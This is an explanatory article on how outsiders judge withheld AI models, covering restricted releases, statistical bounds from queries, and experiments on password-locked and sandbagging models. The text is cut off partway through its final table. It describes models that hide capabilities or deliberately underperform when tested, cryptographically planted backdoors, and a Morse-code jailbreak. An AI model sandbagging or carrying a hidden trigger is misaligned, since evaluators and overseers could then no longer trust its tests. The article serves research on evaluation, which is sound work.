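# How outsiders estimate the capabilities of AI models they cannot fully test

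## Why some models can be fully tested only by their developers

A withheld model is an AI model that its developer has built and described but not made generally available in its full form. A well-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The card covers the model's hacking skill, its possible use in making weapons, its behaviour on unsupervised tasks and its benchmark scores. Few of the card's readers could try the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.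 In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

In the company's own tests, Mythos Preview had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic concluded that wide access could speed up attacks as well as defence. The company notes in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for catastrophic risks, did not require the decision to limit access. Some outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model by arrangement. Everyone else had to judge the claims from the card, the partners' accounts, and the bugs themselves once maintainers had published fixes.

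### The terms

Capability means what a model can do under the best available prompting, tools and training, which may be much more than it usually does. For example, OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that its text generator GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce a good passage. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable. Someone who ran it once and got nonsense would have learned little about its capability.

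Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to summarise and translate just by wording the prompt the right way, though they had not specifically trained it for either task. A model may therefore fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the elicitation was poor, and an evaluator with little access has few ways to find out which.

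A harness is the software around a model in a test: its tools, memory, instructions and limits on attempts. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with the card game Slay the Spire in which a file for keeping notes improved the score of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, three times more than that of an older one, Opus 4.8. The gap between the two models' scores therefore depended partly on whether the tester supplied the file.

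Testers use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to see what a model can do when it does not decline to answer. Anthropic used one for some of its catastrophic-risk analyses of Mythos Preview, while most other results in its card come from the finished model with its safeguards on. A safeguard classifier is a separate system that screens requests or answers and can block or divert them. The classifiers on Fable 5, for example, send flagged questions about hacking to Opus 4.8.

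Evaluators also differ in how much of the model they can access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, like anyone using a chatbot. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's original interface to GPT-3 could return these for the most likely tokens. With white-box access, evaluators can train the model further and inspect its weights (the numbers set by training that make up the model) and activations (the values it computes as it runs). Anthropic had white-box access to Mythos Preview and used it to look for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output.

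### What a partial release lets outsiders test

A developer can publish the weights of a smaller version of a model and withhold the original. Outsiders then have white-box access to the smaller model but no access to the original, so what they can learn about the original depends on how alike the two are. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, the second-largest 6.72 and the medium one 6.07. On that measure the second-largest model was a good stand-in for the largest. But Cornell was a research partner of OpenAI's, and nobody could have worked out the largest model's score from the smaller models alone.

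An API lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Outsiders can use it to measure any behaviour they can prompt and afford to test, but they cannot look inside the model, and the developer decides which settings they can change. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies, none of which can be downloaded. Customers of one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, cannot turn off its reasoning, so they cannot measure how much the reasoning adds.

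Some companies put the full model behind safeguards. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic said they performed effectively the same in the more than 95% of Fable sessions where no classifier intervened. An outsider can test Fable's programming or chart reading at close to full strength, but not the skills that made Anthropic cautious. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers a later version of the pair, shows the same division. The public model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and the restricted one 75.3%, but the table gives no score for the public model on the cybersecurity tests.

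Chosen partners may get the full model under contract and test it on their own systems, within its terms. Anthropic confined the use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so a bank in the programme could measure how well it found bugs but was not licensed to test its chemistry capabilities. Everyone else depends on what partners choose to report. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics" of its predecessor in scans of the Firefox browser. Grinstead has relevant experience and his account is useful, but readers cannot tell from it what Mozilla counted or how much effort went into each scan.

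Outsiders learn the least about a model when only its results are published. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he produced with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a proof-checking program, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. If so, the proof is correct whether or not outsiders trust Anthropic, but checking it does not reveal how many attempts failed or how much of the thinking was Alpöge's.

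### Withheld models since 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). It published a much smaller version instead and then released progressively larger ones, which it called staged release. The table below lists the stages, based on OpenAI's original post and its notices on releasing the third and fourth sizes. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the table uses its later figures.

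| 2019 | Weights released | Still held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion, shared with partners |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion, shared with four research organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | none |

By August, more than five outside groups had told OpenAI they had replicated the model, so the company was withholding something others could build.

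In June 2020, OpenAI changed how it released models by offering GPT-3 through an API and keeping the weights private. This has since become normal for the strongest commercial models. Anthropic restricted access further with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the general public could not even send the model a prompt. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* raised the possibility at the time that partner-only access would become the template for later releases, and reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a similarly small group.

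In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later a US government export-control directive made the company suspend access to both, so for a time outsiders could not use even Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with limits on its cyber functions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The company has since acknowledged that Astra refuses some cyber requests. In a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), it described a later model as better at most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. Schenck (2026), in *Google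 pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, described access on 30 September for a very limited group working on cyber defence, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general availability on 13 October.

Two more restricted models were released in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and rated it "Critical", up from "High" for its predecessor. Four days later, Anthropic renewed its June arrangement, under which anyone can use Fable but access to Mythos requires an application (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Exame reported that OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after postponing GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

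### Reasons for withholding, and the objection

Developers usually cite misuse first when they explain why they restrict access to a model, though the misuse they fear has changed. In 2019 OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributed the limits on GPT-6 Cyber to concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks. Anthropic also cites biological weapons.

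Security gives developers two other reasons to withhold a model. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to let defenders repair critical software before attackers had an equally good tool. Developers may also worry that a model will not stay under their control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Withholding a model solves that problem only partly at best, because the company continues to use it. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

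Developers also limit access because of competitors. A rival can copy some of a model's skill without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such attempts on Fable 5, and OpenAI told reporters in November that it was seeing more of them, according to CNA. Cost is another reason, although companies tend to present it as a reason to ration a model rather than withhold it. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice the price of Fable 5. Even with Fable 5, Anthropic was unsure that it had enough computing capacity and planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first.

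It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each reason mattered, because a company worried about criminals would restrict a model in much the same way as one worried about rivals. People have questioned developers' motives since the practice began. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how others will misuse what they release.

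Neither camp could run the 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had chosen its published samples by hand and believed them "not too unrepresentative", but only the company and, later, its partners could check. The critics' best point is that a restriction that keeps a model from attackers also shields the developer's claims about it from outside checks, even when the developer is acting in good faith.

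Anthropic's November 2026 benchmark table for Mythos 5.2 lists the model at 76.3% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. According to a note under the table, each lab's scores come from its own set of tasks, so the 15-point gap may be due as much to the tasks as to the models. To find out, someone would need vetted access to both models and permission to run the same tasks on each.

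The argument over GPT-2 ended in November 2019, when OpenAI released the full weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could then test the model, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction on Mythos Preview. Two months later, the public got Fable 5, with safeguards over the hacking skills that had led to the restriction.

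## What queries alone can and cannot establish

If an outsider with black-box access sees a model solve a task and can check the solution, they know the model can do it. If the model fails, they know only that it did not solve the task with that prompt, those tools and that many attempts, and another tester may succeed with a different prompt.

### Why an outside score is usually a lower bound

An outsider's test score therefore usually shows the least a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises treating evaluation results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin, since untried prompts or supporting software might bring out more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is a claim about one testing configuration. It cites Apollo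 Research, which tests AI models, as observing that models that fail without tools or examples often succeed with better elicitation.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. These gaps also do not mean that a model is hiding something. A success in testing does not show how often the model will attempt the task in real use or how reliably it will succeed.

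An outside score can also be too high. If the test questions were in the model's training data, it may have memorised the answers and be unable to solve new problems of the same kind. A faulty grader may accept a program that passes a few weak checks but does not do what the task required. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing. In each case the tester counts successes that do not demonstrate the capability, so the score is no longer a lower bound.

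A success is stronger evidence of a capability when the test rarely reports false successes. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the test reports a success by mistake. If ε is 1%, the odds are multiplied by 100, and if it is 20%, they are multiplied by five.

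Even a correct score may be a poor guide to danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical and biological evaluations generally test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. The report concludes that it is unclear whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

### What repeated failures and repeated attempts show

Failures do become informative when there are enough of them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes, known as the 95% upper bound:

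*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 failures, the upper bound on the model's success rate is about 26%, so the model might still succeed one time in four. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1%. When the number of failures *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

The number of failure-free tests needed depends on the confidence level too. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control systems trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence it would take 59. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate after zero errors in 20 cases, and adds that the bound guarantees nothing about kinds of case outside the sample. Capability estimates need the same caution, because 300 failures with a bad prompt limit the plausible success rate only for that prompt,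 and a better prompt may do much better.

A related formula gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will probably look incapable to someone who tries once, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. How much the extra attempts help depends on whether that person can recognise a success. A hacker can run 100 candidate exploits and keep the one that works, whereas someone with 100 different recipes for a chemical may have no safe or cheap way to find the right one. The formula also applies to grading errors. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

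At the price Anthropic charged partners for Mythos Preview, one attempt at a long hacking task would have cost $25 if it used 200,000 output tokens, not counting input tokens. The table uses $25 per attempt.

| Attempts | Upper bound after zero successes | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | Cost at $25 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | $250 |
| 100 | 3% | 63% | $2,500 |
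| 300 | 1% | 95% | $7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | $75,000 |

A bound ten times lower costs roughly ten times as much to establish. A tester with money for 1,000 attempts who spreads them over 100 different tasks can make only ten attempts at each, which leaves a bound of 26% on every task the model never solves. Under a rate limit of 50 attempts a day, 3,000 attempts take two months, and by then the developer may have changed the model.

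The public can make far more attempts than any tester. If a model succeeds at something once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it succeed. If users later make 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The same problem affects tests of whether a model gives harmful answers. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, a popular suite of 520 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of eight published suites that Kaur examined. But if a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, 299 are enough, so a clean result from an ordinary test suite can be good evidence that harmful answers are not common.

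### Where independence fails

All these figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts are often correlated. If the developer has turned off the randomness in a model's answers, sending the same prompt 100 times produces the same answer each time and amounts to one trial. Varying the prompt helps, but the variants tend to produce similar results. Suppose a test has 300 prompts in groups of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. The standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, leaving the equivalent of about 88 independent prompts. The upper bound after zero successes rises from 1% to about 3.3%. Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation.

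An average success rate can also mislead. A model that averages 1% across 100 tasks might solve every task 1% of the time, or it might solve one task every time and the others never. In the second case, 100 more attempts at an unsolved task would all fail, although applying the formula to the average gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

When a skilled tester adapts each prompt to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on those before it. Kaur shows that a single campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose it draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it draws none, that is as much evidence of safety as clean answers to roughly 4,400 prompts from a fixed list used to tell a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Those percentages are invented. To find the real ones, a tester would have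 to try the campaign on a model already known to have the capability, and an outsider would then have to assume that the withheld model responds in much the same way.

That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly. All its failures then have the same cause, so running more trials adds little information.

### Behaviour tied to a rare input

The formulas also assume that every attempt has some chance of success. But some behaviour appears only in response to a particular kind of input, and a tester who never sends that input has no chance of seeing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a recent system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after its release, and they could have sent thousands of requests in plain English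 without finding it.

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that if a trigger occurs in a fraction ε of randomly chosen test inputs, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to reduce the chance of missing it to η. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million queries.

The preprint also gives a lower limit on the error in a tester's estimate of the risk. Suppose two models behave identically except on the trigger, where one is harmless and the other harmful. A tester who has not hit the trigger has the same evidence about both, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that the average error is at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*, where *m* is the number of random queries, ε is the chance that each one hits the trigger, δ is how often the trigger occurs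 in real use, and *L* is the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1. If the one-in-a-million trigger comes up in every real use and causes the maximum harm, the tester's estimate after 100,000 queries is still off by at least about 23 percentage points on average.

That is a large error, but it depends on the trigger being much more common in real use than in the test, as snowstorms might be for a self-driving car tested in a warm country. For testers who choose each query based on earlier answers, the minimum error Srivastava guarantees is less than one in a million in the same example. The theorem therefore doesn't show how well a clever search might do against a trigger that matters in practice. To get a stronger result against testers who adapt their queries, Srivastava has to assume that someone with secret information can activate the behaviour.

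*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how this could work for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

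The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ.

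The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, no efficient tester with black-box access can tell the backdoored classifier from the original. Someone who could read the model might notice the signature check, because this construction does not disguise it. For certain simple neural networks, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain undetectable to someone who can see all the weights, under stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are.

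These results concern sabotage, in which someone deliberately plants a behaviour and keeps the key to it. An ordinary capability, such as finding bugs in software, comes from training and has no key, so a user can call on it by describing the task. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly distinguish their backdoors from the naturally occurring inputs that fool classifiers, which anyone may find and exploit. Their theorem shows that queries alone cannot certify that a model from an untrusted developer contains no backdoor. It gives no reason to think that outsiders underestimate a model's chemistry or programming skill. If they do, poor elicitation is the more likely cause.

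### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on the hundredth try, so the researchers measure how likely the model is to produce the unwanted behaviour for each query in a small test set. After transforming each probability *p* into −log(−log *p*), they found that the highest values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

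The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

An outsider would struggle to replicate this because, in most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular output directly, which requires at least grey-box access. When they estimated the probabilities by sampling instead, they used 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each, which is at least a million answers. They also assumed that the test queries resembled the ones people would send later and did not model attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

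Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes drawing answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then weighting each by how likely the target model is to write it. But calculating the weights requires the target's probabilities, which a black-box tester cannot see. Other methods listed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) use the model's activations and so need white-box access.

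*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using queries alone. Its method, RareTrap, generates random prompts with the help of a separate model, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, makes variations on them and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that only one in 1,000 of the original prompts would produce. The researchers used RareTrap to estimate the probability of excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate.

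The probability describes RareTrap's artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say it should not be read as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Length is also unusually convenient to study, because the method can use an answer that is somewhat too long to decide where to search next. A failed attempt at a working exploit may provide no such guidance.

Testers can instead estimate how much they have yet to discover. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. The bound is designed to hold whenever the testers stop, which would suit outsiders who may run out of money at any point. The paper's simulations drew 3,000 sessions at a time from a known set of 4,961. Outsiders studying a withheld model have no such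 set and would have to guess what real use looks like.

### What an audit is for

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should have more than queries. They list five limits of black-box methods:

- There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.
- Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. When they get a refusal, for example, they may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter.
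- Results depend on the auditor's choice of questions, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.
- Explanations of a system's decisions based only on its inputs and outputs are often wrong.
- The results give developers little help in fixing what the audit finds.

Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. Queries can reveal a failure, but Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to find evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with white-box access could also check whether the model's internal representations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the representations do not, the model can hardly adjust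 its answers to users' politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to apply the most thorough of them to large models. They also recommend giving auditors access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied on her blog, mathbabe, that all five points were wrong (*Black box auditing is fine*, 2024). She wrote that she does not have to guess which inputs matter because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated real people. She accepts that black-box methods cannot show where a system goes wrong, but thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether it does. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning does not concern her, and she considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense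 anyway. She also argues that an auditor who was paid to fix problems as well as find them would have a conflict of interest.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side wants an audit to answer a different question. O'Neil asks whether a system is harming people now. If a hospital's software gives Black patients worse care, the records can show the harm without anyone looking inside the software. Casper and colleagues also ask what a system might do in circumstances that have not arisen yet, including after someone has attacked it or trained it further, and records of past decisions cannot settle that question.

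O'Neil's answer is convincing for her question, provided the auditor can get the records. It helps less with withheld models, because the developer and its partners hold whatever records exist, and these show only what people have asked the model to do so far. A regulator can use her method to check whether a bank's software turned down too many women. But a regulator who wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon needs an answer before there are any records to study.

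## Experiments in which the hidden capability is known

To measure how often an evaluation misses a capability, researchers need a model they know has it. Outsiders can rarely be sure of that with a withheld model, so several research groups have taken models with a known skill, trained them not to show it, and measured how much of it an evaluator could recover.

Researchers usually train a strong model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. An evaluator who does not know the password then tries to raise the model's score, and the researchers compare the result with the model's score when given the password. If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, an evaluator who raises its score to 60% has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points.

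### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They locked models of about seven billion parameters from DeepSeek and Mistral, mostly by training them to imitate a one-billion-parameter model. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

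The researchers then tested what an evaluator could recover by training the model further. On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct worked answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. But training on a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

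The quality of the worked answers mattered more than their number. When the answers came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed well below the level they reached with the password, however many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of one of Anthropic's evaluations, which tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

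An evaluator who has no worked answers but can check whether an answer is correct can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few right answers to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, so their experiments provide little evidence about evaluators who can only send queries. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), strengthened the lock by adding circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts the internal activity behind chosen outputs. According to Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the resulting model resisted prompting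 on programming tasks but not further training.

### The auditing games

In these experiments the evaluator knew that the model was hiding something. A real evaluator doesn't know this, and may accuse a model that is already doing its best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both false accusations and failures to detect sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led the study. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

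Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, had hidden capabilities. Both were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate a Llama with eight billion. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three had no hidden capabilities, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. The last, Yew, was the small Llama padded to look bigger. The blue team had an unaltered copy of the small Llama to use as a trusted comparison.

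In the first round, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second round, it had 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it hid | Round 1, no training | Round 2, with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Skill on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
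| Oak | Hacking skill | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The blue team got one model right in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because to win, the rules required it to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of being one.

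Prompting misled the team most. The team expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one when given the right prompt, but many prompts helped the honest models as much or more, including some that had nothing to do with the task. The team also suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, which was just how the small Llama behaved.

White-box access helped more. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also gave high readings for double negatives, and they did not work at all on Oak. The team had no good way to tell a true signal from a false one, so it gave the probes little weight. The result somewhat supports Casper and colleagues' case for letting auditors look inside a model, since the probes detected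 something in Cedar that the transcripts did not show. It also suggests an auditor would need to know how often a probe raises false alarms before relying on it.

Training was the most effective method. Training on one correct worked answer always raised Cedar's scores above the level the password unlocked. The blue team trained Oak on other tasks without effect, became less suspicious of it, and ran out of time to try training on the hacking challenges. When the researchers trained Oak on a worked hacking example after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than unlock the hidden capability.

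For the same reason, a large gain does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Baobab, an honest model, improved by ten points on difficult science questions after seeing one example. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tasks they want to test.

Training models not to refuse harmful requests had recovered hidden performance in earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*, but it recovered none in this experiment. A model trained this way, called a helpful-only model, could therefore answer every question in a test and still underperform.

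The evaluators had done better in an easier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to fool them. They caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms. With one blue team and ten models across both games, the study is too small to give reliable error rates, but it shows that evaluators who do reasonably well when sandbagging is crudely hidden can do very badly when it is hidden well.

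### What evaluators gain by modifying a model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 models, while the UK institute's games compared methods on only a handful. All 65 were versions of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge using eight different methods. Che and colleagues compared five techniques that change only the input with six that change the model's weights or activations.

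The removal method with the best overall score reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The most effective input raised accuracy to 28%, and the most effective modification to the model raised it to 66%. An evaluator limited to inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, although modifying the model recovered 40 of the 44 lost points.

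On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much of the hidden capability as the best input did. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a technique that most of the researchers had not seen, and further training did at least as well as this technique on 60 models. So an evaluator who can modify a model gets a more cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might later bring out, though not a guaranteed upper limit. Some of the input techniques used the model's internals to choose the input, so a black-box tester might have recovered even less.

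Some of the training used biology papers, so it may have retaught the models the material rather than uncovered knowledge they still had. The distinction may not matter much to a safety evaluator if an attacker could do the same training, but it matters more to an outsider trying to estimate what a withheld model can do without further training.

### How much scores rise without retraining

Most outsiders cannot modify a withheld model, but they can often give the version they have better tools, better prompts and more attempts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on such improvements and on inexpensive further training. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most of the techniques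 matched the effect of more than five times as much computing power, and some matched more than 20 times as much.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured gains on six newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran the models on five benchmarks, with larger token limits than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the first HealthBench figure, which uses that benchmark's own scale.

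| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from resubmitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
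| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

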